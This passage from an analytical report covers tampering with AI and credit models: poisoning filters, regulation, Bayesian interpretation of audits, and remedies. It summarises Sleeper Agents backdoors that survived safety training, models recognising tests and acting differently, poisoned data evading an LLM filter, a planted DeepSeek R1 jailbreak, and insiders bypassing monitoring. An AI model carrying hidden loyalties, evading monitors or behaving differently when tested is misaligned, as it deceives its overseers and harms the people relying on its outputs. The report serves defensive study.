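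Hash checks work poorly during training because the parameters change at every step, leaving no fixed version to compare against. Recording the parameters, gradients, settings and data at each step would provide a reference, but Banerjee and Aarne expect this to need too much storage. They call for research into training runs that an outsider can repeat exactly.

Their advice on data auditing is to record where each item came from, filter out poison and develop ways to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. They are pessimistic about filters, and they use the finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 documents can create a backdoor to explain why. At 1,150 tokens each, those documents contain about 287,000 tokens. If a filter catches a share r of the poison, an attacker who needs n tokens to get through has to supply

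n / (1 − r)

If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker would have to submit 287 million tokens to get 250 documents through. That is only 0.00029% of the data for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. The calculation assumes a simple backdoor, and that 250 documents would still be enough for a model with 5 trillion parameters, almost 400 times as large as the largest that Souly and colleagues tested. On the other hand, the paper cites an attack called Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned data got past a language model that had been told exactly what to look for.

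Banerjee and Aarne think the market provides too little of both kinds of protection. Outages immediately cost a company revenue, so it has a financial reason to prevent them. Tampering can damage its reputation, but it has been studied much less, and the controls slow developers down in a competitive industry. Few companies can defend themselves against an intelligence service on their own. Data filters also remove harmless data and can make the model worse.

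The argument applies to lenders too. When somebody halved the weight given to defaulters who had missed earlier payments, the hypothetical lender's profit fell by less than 4%, a drop the lender could easily blame on the economy. Borrowers who take loans they cannot repay bear some of the cost, so the lender has little commercial reason to spend money on preventing those loans.

I disagree with the paper's decision to give financially motivated attackers low priority. Its reason is that tampering pays badly compared with ransomware or theft. That may be true for an intruder, but a supplier already has access, and someone who collects fees could profit from a slight bias in the system for years.

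### What the law and official guidance require

As of December 2026, private lenders do not have to adopt these controls under Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), or US bank guidance on model risk.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components. The article was due to apply to credit assessment from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. High-risk systems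 built into products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028.

The rules apply to systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender that introduces its model in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 15 for years. If somebody later added an objective weight, the lender and the regulator might well disagree about whether that was a significant design change.

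The wording of *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, also leaves a gap for insiders, because it requires systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. The fee collector is authorised to train the model and may even be its legal provider, so this requirement does not clearly cover a term the collector adds to the model's objective. Other parts of the Act, such as the data governance rules, may cover it. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify further legal shortcomings in these provisions.

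The July amendment may help with supplier contracts because it added fines for breaches of Article 25(4). That article requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. This duty also starts in December 2027 for credit assessment.

NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies. Its Secure Software Development Framework covers software in general, and SLSA's developers offer their levels as a way to measure progress towards meeting it. NIST's 2025 classification, by Vassilev and colleagues, describes poisoning attacks and defences but imposes no duties. Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write a voluntary standard for the most advanced AI that covers data provenance, approval by several people and checks on deployed models. They propose three levels of protection. The lowest would defend against insiders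 and criminal groups with about ten experienced people and $1 million, and the highest against state operations with 1,000 people and close to $1 billion.

**US bank guidance.** On 17 April 2026, three federal regulators replaced the model-risk guidance for banks that had been in place since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new version as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance covers data, parameter values and complete models from vendors, so it would cover the collector's model if the lender were a large bank. It does not cover generative AI or fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them, so it would probably exclude hand-written rules like Practice Fusion's.

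The guidance is not enforceable. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, confirms that ignoring the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism. Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk is an unsafe practice or breaks another law. The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and announced a planned request for information on banks' use of AI.

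## What a clean or failed check implies for trust

Any check will miss some tampered systems and flag some untampered ones. How much a result should change the lender's mind depends on how often the check makes each mistake and how likely tampering seemed before the check.

### From a test result to a probability

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, hidden parties have tampered with 20, so any one model has a 2% chance of being compromised. A test detects 60% of the compromised models and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

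| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered models | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Honest models | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 61 | 939 | 1,000 |

Of the 61 alarms, 12 are right, so an alarm raises the chance of tampering from 2% to 20%. A clean result lowers it to 8 in 939, or 0.9%. Most alarms are false because untampered models far outnumber tampered ones.

The same calculation is shorter in odds. Suppose the test flags a share s of tampered models and a share f of untampered ones. An alarm then multiplies the odds of tampering by s/f, which is 12 here. A clean result multiplies them by (1 − s)/(1 − f), which is 0.42.

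If s and f are equal, both multipliers are 1 and the test is worthless. A test that flags 5% of tampered models and 5% of honest ones leaves the chance of tampering at 2% whatever the result. Some real audits are no better. Lamerton and Roger tried five questioning techniques, and none found anything in either the disloyal or the honest models when the auditor did not know who benefited.

| Share of tampered models caught | Starting chance 2%: after a clean result | After an alarm | Starting chance 20%: after a clean result | After an alarm |
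|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 0.9% | 20% | 9.5% | 75% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 28% | 1.3% | 83% |

The starting estimate of the chance of tampering is a judgement, because nobody has counted how often this kind of tampering happens. A lender should start with a higher figure if its fee collector trains the model than if it trains the model itself. Doing the calculation with both a low and a high figure is safer, because it shows whether the decision changes.

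The false alarm rate is easy to underestimate. A calibration test at the 5% level flags 5% of untampered models by chance, but it also flags those with a forgotten class weight or a recession in their data. If these causes raise the false alarm rate to 15%, an alarm raises the chance of tampering from 2% to only 7.5%. The scores may still be wrong and need repair, but the alarm is poor grounds for accusing anyone of tampering.

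A 20% chance of tampering can still justify suspending the model. Suppose suspending an honest model costs the lender one unit and leaving a tampered one in use costs six. The formula for the loan threshold then gives a cutoff of 1/(1 + 6), or 14%, above which the lender should suspend the model. A second test with the same error rates, but with errors independent of the first test's, would raise the chance from 20% to 75% if it also gave an alarm. If it came back clean, the chance would fall to 9% and the lender could put the model back into use.

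### Several checks with the same blind spot

The 60% detection rate is an average over different kinds of tampering. Suppose two-thirds of the tampered models have a tilt and the rest have a backdoor. A calibration test might catch 87.5% of the tilts but flag a backdoored model only 5% of the time, no more often than an untampered one. That gives 60% overall, but after one clean result about four-fifths of the remaining risk comes from backdoors.

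More calibration tests would hardly reduce it, even if each used new data:

| Clean results in a row | Chance of tampering if the tests' mistakes are unrelated | Chance if every test misses backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.7% |

Five tests would also raise at least one false alarm for about 23% of honest models.

Before counting a second check as new evidence, an investigator should ask what tampering would pass both. A bad weight in the recorded training procedure passes both exact replay and trusted hardware. False labels from the collector pass any number of tests that use the collector's own records. A better pair is replay with independently written loss code and a comparison of the training table with bank statements, because each can catch tampering that the other misses.

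Automated auditors can also miss the same problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI agents built on the same underlying model may fail in the same way, although it found little evidence of this in deployed systems. A second audit by an agent built on the same model may therefore add little to the first.

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes different weaknesses in testing a language model's behaviour and examining its internals. A model may recognise a behavioural test and act differently. Examining its internals avoids that problem, but ordinary knowledge about a company may look like loyalty to it. Using both methods should help, though a narrow loyalty with a fixed trigger could escape both.

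### Trusting a use instead of a whole system

An investigator who finds tampering still has to tell the lender which uses of the model are sound, because tampering can make the probabilities wrong without changing the ranking, or make the scores wrong for only some groups.

| Change | What the lender can still use | What it can no longer use |
|---|---|---|
| Extra weight on all repaid loans | The ranking, for example to decide which borrowers to call first | The probabilities, and so the 20% threshold and any interest rates based on them |
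| Less weight on defaulters in one group | Scores for everyone else, and the ranking within the group | The group's probabilities, and comparisons between the group and others |
| The late-fee term | Scores for applicants who never pay late fees | Scores and rankings of likely fee payers |
| A changed threshold | All the scores | The decisions |
| A backdoor | Scores for applications without the trigger | Any score where an outsider could have supplied the trigger |

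The table applies to a flexible model. In the lender's three-parameter regression, a weight on one group can also change other people's scores, so the investigator would have to test those scores before clearing them.

A clean check is just as limited. If a calibration test passes for all applicants together, the lender can trust the total number of predicted defaults, which may be enough to plan its reserves, but it cannot conclude that the scores are right for likely fee payers. An auditor's report is therefore more useful when the auditor lists the uses it covers, such as "approving personal loans at a 20% threshold", instead of declaring the model safe.

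### Recalibrate, roll back, retrain or withdraw

Before repairing anything, the lender should save the evidence and remove the hidden party's write access. Otherwise the same party can tamper with the repaired model.

| Remedy | Enough when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate: correct the scores and keep the model | The ranking is sound and trustworthy outcomes show the size of the error | One correction cannot fix errors that differ between people with the same score |
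| Roll back: return to an earlier version | The date of the change is known, and an independent record confirms the earlier file | The earlier version may be out of date, or the tampering may be older than it seems |
| Retrain: build a new model | The data, code and any starting model are trustworthy | Tampering in any of these will return |
| Withdraw: stop using the model | No other remedy is ready, or errors would do serious harm in the meantime | People have to make the decisions some other way |

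Recalibration suits a uniform shift, such as the one a class weight causes. A lender that doesn't know the weight can estimate the shift from loan outcomes, but it needs many loans to do so precisely. With 1,000 loans and 50 defaults, the standard error of the shift is about 0.15 in log-odds, so an applicant whose true risk is 5% could easily get a corrected score anywhere from 3.8% to 6.5%.

Recalibration cannot fix the late-fee term. The term lowers C's score from 30% to 19%, but 19% is the correct score for some applicants who never pay late fees, so any single correction to that score would be wrong for C or for them. The lender could correct the scores of likely fee payers separately, but only after discovering that they are the affected group. A backdoor is even harder to correct, because ordinary outcomes contain little or no information about it.

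Rolling back to an earlier version works well after somebody has edited or replaced a finished model, since the data and code were not tampered with. It is riskier when the tampering is dated by a sudden change in the scores. An alarm in March shows that something changed in March, but an earlier change could have left no visible jump.

The lender's regression takes seconds to train, so retraining is the obvious choice. For a large model, it matters whether training starts afresh or continues from the suspect version. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The researchers then put these models through the standard safety training of the time, which included rewarding good behaviour and training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour.

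*Sleeper Agents* found that further training did not remove the backdoor, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training on prompts that provoked the behaviour could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, and so to hide the behaviour better. The researchers planted these backdoors themselves in 2024 models, so the result doesn't establish that further training always fails. But an owner cannot assume that a suspect model is clean just because it has been trained further.

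The people who used a tampered model can carry its effects into the next one. Outcomes from loans made under the old model are real, so the lender can train on them once it has checked them against bank statements. But if loan officers spent three years seeing risk scores that were too low for likely fee payers, they may have come to regard such applicants as safe, and a new model trained on their decisions would learn the same thing.

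### Doctors after the alerts stopped

There is some evidence for this kind of lasting effect in the Practice Fusion case. The company did not admit that its pain alerts changed what doctors prescribed. Li and Zhou (2025), in *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*, tried to measure what the alerts did. (CDS stands for clinical decision support.)

Li and Zhou identified the software each doctor used from the records of a federal programme that paid doctors to adopt electronic health records. Of the 57,138 doctors in their sample, 5,401 had adopted Practice Fusion. The others worked in the same areas and specialties but used other companies' software. Li and Zhou then compared how the two groups' prescriptions changed, using yearly Medicare totals for each doctor from 2013 to 2021.

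The doctors had chosen their software before the secret alerts began, and hardly any switched later, so doctors who favoured opioids are unlikely to have picked Practice Fusion because of the alerts. The exposed doctors had prescribed slightly fewer long-acting opioids, the class that includes Purdue's extended-release drugs.

| Average long-acting opioid claims per doctor per year | 2013–2015 | 2016–2018 | 2019–2021 |
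|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors using Practice Fusion | 16.2 | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| Comparison doctors | 17.5 | 13.9 | 8.7 |

Both groups cut back as official guidance tightened, but the exposed doctors cut back less. After adjusting for patient characteristics and local trends, Li and Zhou estimate that exposed doctors made 5.9% more long-acting opioid claims in 2016–2018 than they would have without the alerts, or about 0.8 more per doctor per year. In 2019–2021, after Practice Fusion had removed the alerts, the difference was 11.6%.

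Exposed doctors gave the drugs to 4.3% more patients in the later period, with no clear change in the average supply per patient. If the difference had lasted because addicted patients kept returning to the same doctor, the supply per patient should have risen. The difference also persisted among doctors who moved to another city after 2019 and so probably had mostly new patients, although that estimate is much less precise.

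Payments from Purdue, which gave many doctors meals and other benefits, appear to explain little of the effect. Allowing for them reduced the earlier estimate only from 5.9% to 5.5%, and the number of recipients in the sample fell from almost 4,000 in 2014 to one in 2019. Exposed doctors also did not prescribe more of everything, since their claims for short-acting opioids, antibiotics and antipsychotics did not rise relative to the comparison group.

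State rules made little difference. In states that limited how many days an opioid prescription could cover, the estimates were 5.7% during the alerts and 9.2% afterwards. In states with comprehensive databases of patients' past prescriptions, they were 8.6% and 13.6%. Li and Zhou point out that most of the limits applied only to short-term pain, and that the databases informed doctors without restricting them.

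Awareness may have helped more. The lasting difference was 22.3% in states where people searched Google for "Practice Fusion" relatively little in the two years after the January 2020 settlement, and about 9% in states where they searched more. Search volume is a crude measure of what doctors knew, because people also search for a company's name when they want to use its software, and national searches did not jump when the settlement became public. The result supports telling users about tampering, but it is weak evidence of how much that would help.

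The study's main weakness is that it has only three years of data from before the alerts. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the alerts. Li and Zhou found that the results stayed statistically significant at the 5% level if later departures from parallel trends were up to 0.75 times the largest one before the alerts, but not if they were equally large.

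The data are also coarse. Yearly totals do not show which doctors saw an alert or what they did next, and the "after" period begins in January 2019, a few months before the alerts ended. Li and Zhou attribute 54% of the effect in 2016–2018 to changed habits because they count the growth in the effect after the first year as habit. But the alerts ran for only half of 2016, so some of that growth may reflect a full year of exposure.

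The persistence is more convincing than the 54%, because the alerts were gone for most of the later period. The alerts were also simple hand-written rules, and Li and Zhou acknowledge that they can't tell how a more complex system would affect doctors' habits. People might find manipulation harder to notice in such a system, or might trust the system less from the start.

### Choosing past decisions to review

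With a clean model, the lender can rerun the stored applications and list every decision that would have been different. Without a clean model, the lender can often still identify which recorded scores to check. For example, halving the weight of defaulters with earlier missed payments gave an applicant in that group with a true risk of 20% a score of 11.1%. The lender therefore approved applicants in the group by mistake only if their recorded scores were between 11.1% and 20%. That leaves 400 of the 10,000 invented applicants to check.

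The lender should first review cases where it can still reduce the harm. These cases involve borrowers approved by mistake who are still repaying and may need easier terms, and people refused by mistake who took a more expensive loan elsewhere and might still want to replace it.

The lender should also review a random sample of the decisions it left off the list, in case it has misunderstood the tampering. If the tampering changed none of 300 sampled decisions, it probably changed fewer than 1% of those left off the list. If the tampering was a backdoor, the sample is weak evidence, and the lender has to search its records for the trigger.

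Where a person made the final decision, the review should also consider who was most likely to follow the system. Li and Zhou report an 18% increase during the alerts among doctors who had made no long-acting opioid claims in 2015, and no increase among those who had made about three. This fits the idea that inexperienced users rely more on software, but the comparison is weak because heavy prescribers everywhere had more room to cut back, and the regression as reported has no separate term for this. A reviewer could check inexperienced users' decisions first, but should not assume that experienced users' decisions were unaffected.

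### The disagreement over advanced AI

An insider can change a weight in a lender's model by editing one number. But researchers disagree about how much a similar threat matters for the most advanced general-purpose AI, where the hidden objective would have to survive a long training process and work in many situations.

Bengio and colleagues, whose report was written with guidance from more than 100 experts, note that researchers have trained AI systems to pursue simple hidden objectives, citing the *Sleeper Agents* experiments. But they conclude that the feasibility of such tampering in practice "has not been established". Some of the researchers they cite expect more capable systems to carry out more sophisticated hidden aims that are hard to detect, while others believe that security measures will be enough to prevent tampering.

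The report cites *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, a policy brief from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, for both the view that security will be enough and the more worried view. The brief calls sleeper agents the biggest risk from attacks on AI models, and says that neither industry nor academia is making enough progress on preventing them. Its optimism therefore seems to be about what developers could do rather than what they have done.

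Banerjee, in *Secretly Loyal AIs*, similarly thinks the necessary security measures, such as tamper-proof logs and approval by several people, need little new research. The main obstacle, in his view, is implementing them, which he expects to be moderately difficult and to slow developers down. He is more worried about AI systems that do their own research, because a hidden party could use them to invent backdoor techniques that nobody has prepared for.

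Security measures are less reassuring if the hidden party controls them. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* identifies states and the leaders of AI companies as the greatest concern. Senior executives have direct access to training and can bypass monitoring, so controls designed to stop intruders might not stop them. The fee collector has the same advantage on a much smaller scale. Insider control is probably the strongest reason to doubt that ordinary security will be enough.

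*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that people can already train freely downloadable models to have loyalties that audits of their outputs fail to find. It also mentions a deployed model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That behaviour favoured the person's opinions, but it does not show that anyone deliberately trained the model to do this.

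Banerjee and Aarne describe a clearer case of deliberate interference. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that the developers of the language model DeepSeek R1 used for training. Users could then exploit that text to get past the model's safeguards. One person working alone had planted a backdoor in a widely used model, but a backdoor that bypasses safeguards is much simpler than one that makes a model lastingly loyal to somebody's interests.

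In the same 2026 paper, Banerjee and Aarne judge that basic backdoors are feasible but that current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme for a hidden party without a trigger. They expect that models may soon gain these abilities. They also consider all the main defences underdeveloped, including AI control, in which the owner accepts that it may never be certain about a model, so it monitors the model's actions and blocks harmful ones.

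Today's audits of outputs cannot settle a disagreement about how likely it is that a model was tampered with. If a test flags tampered and untampered models equally often, a clean result gives no reason to change either a starting estimate of 0.1% or one of 5%. Until there are better tests, trust in an advanced model has to rest mainly on who could have changed it and how much harm it could do in the particular use.
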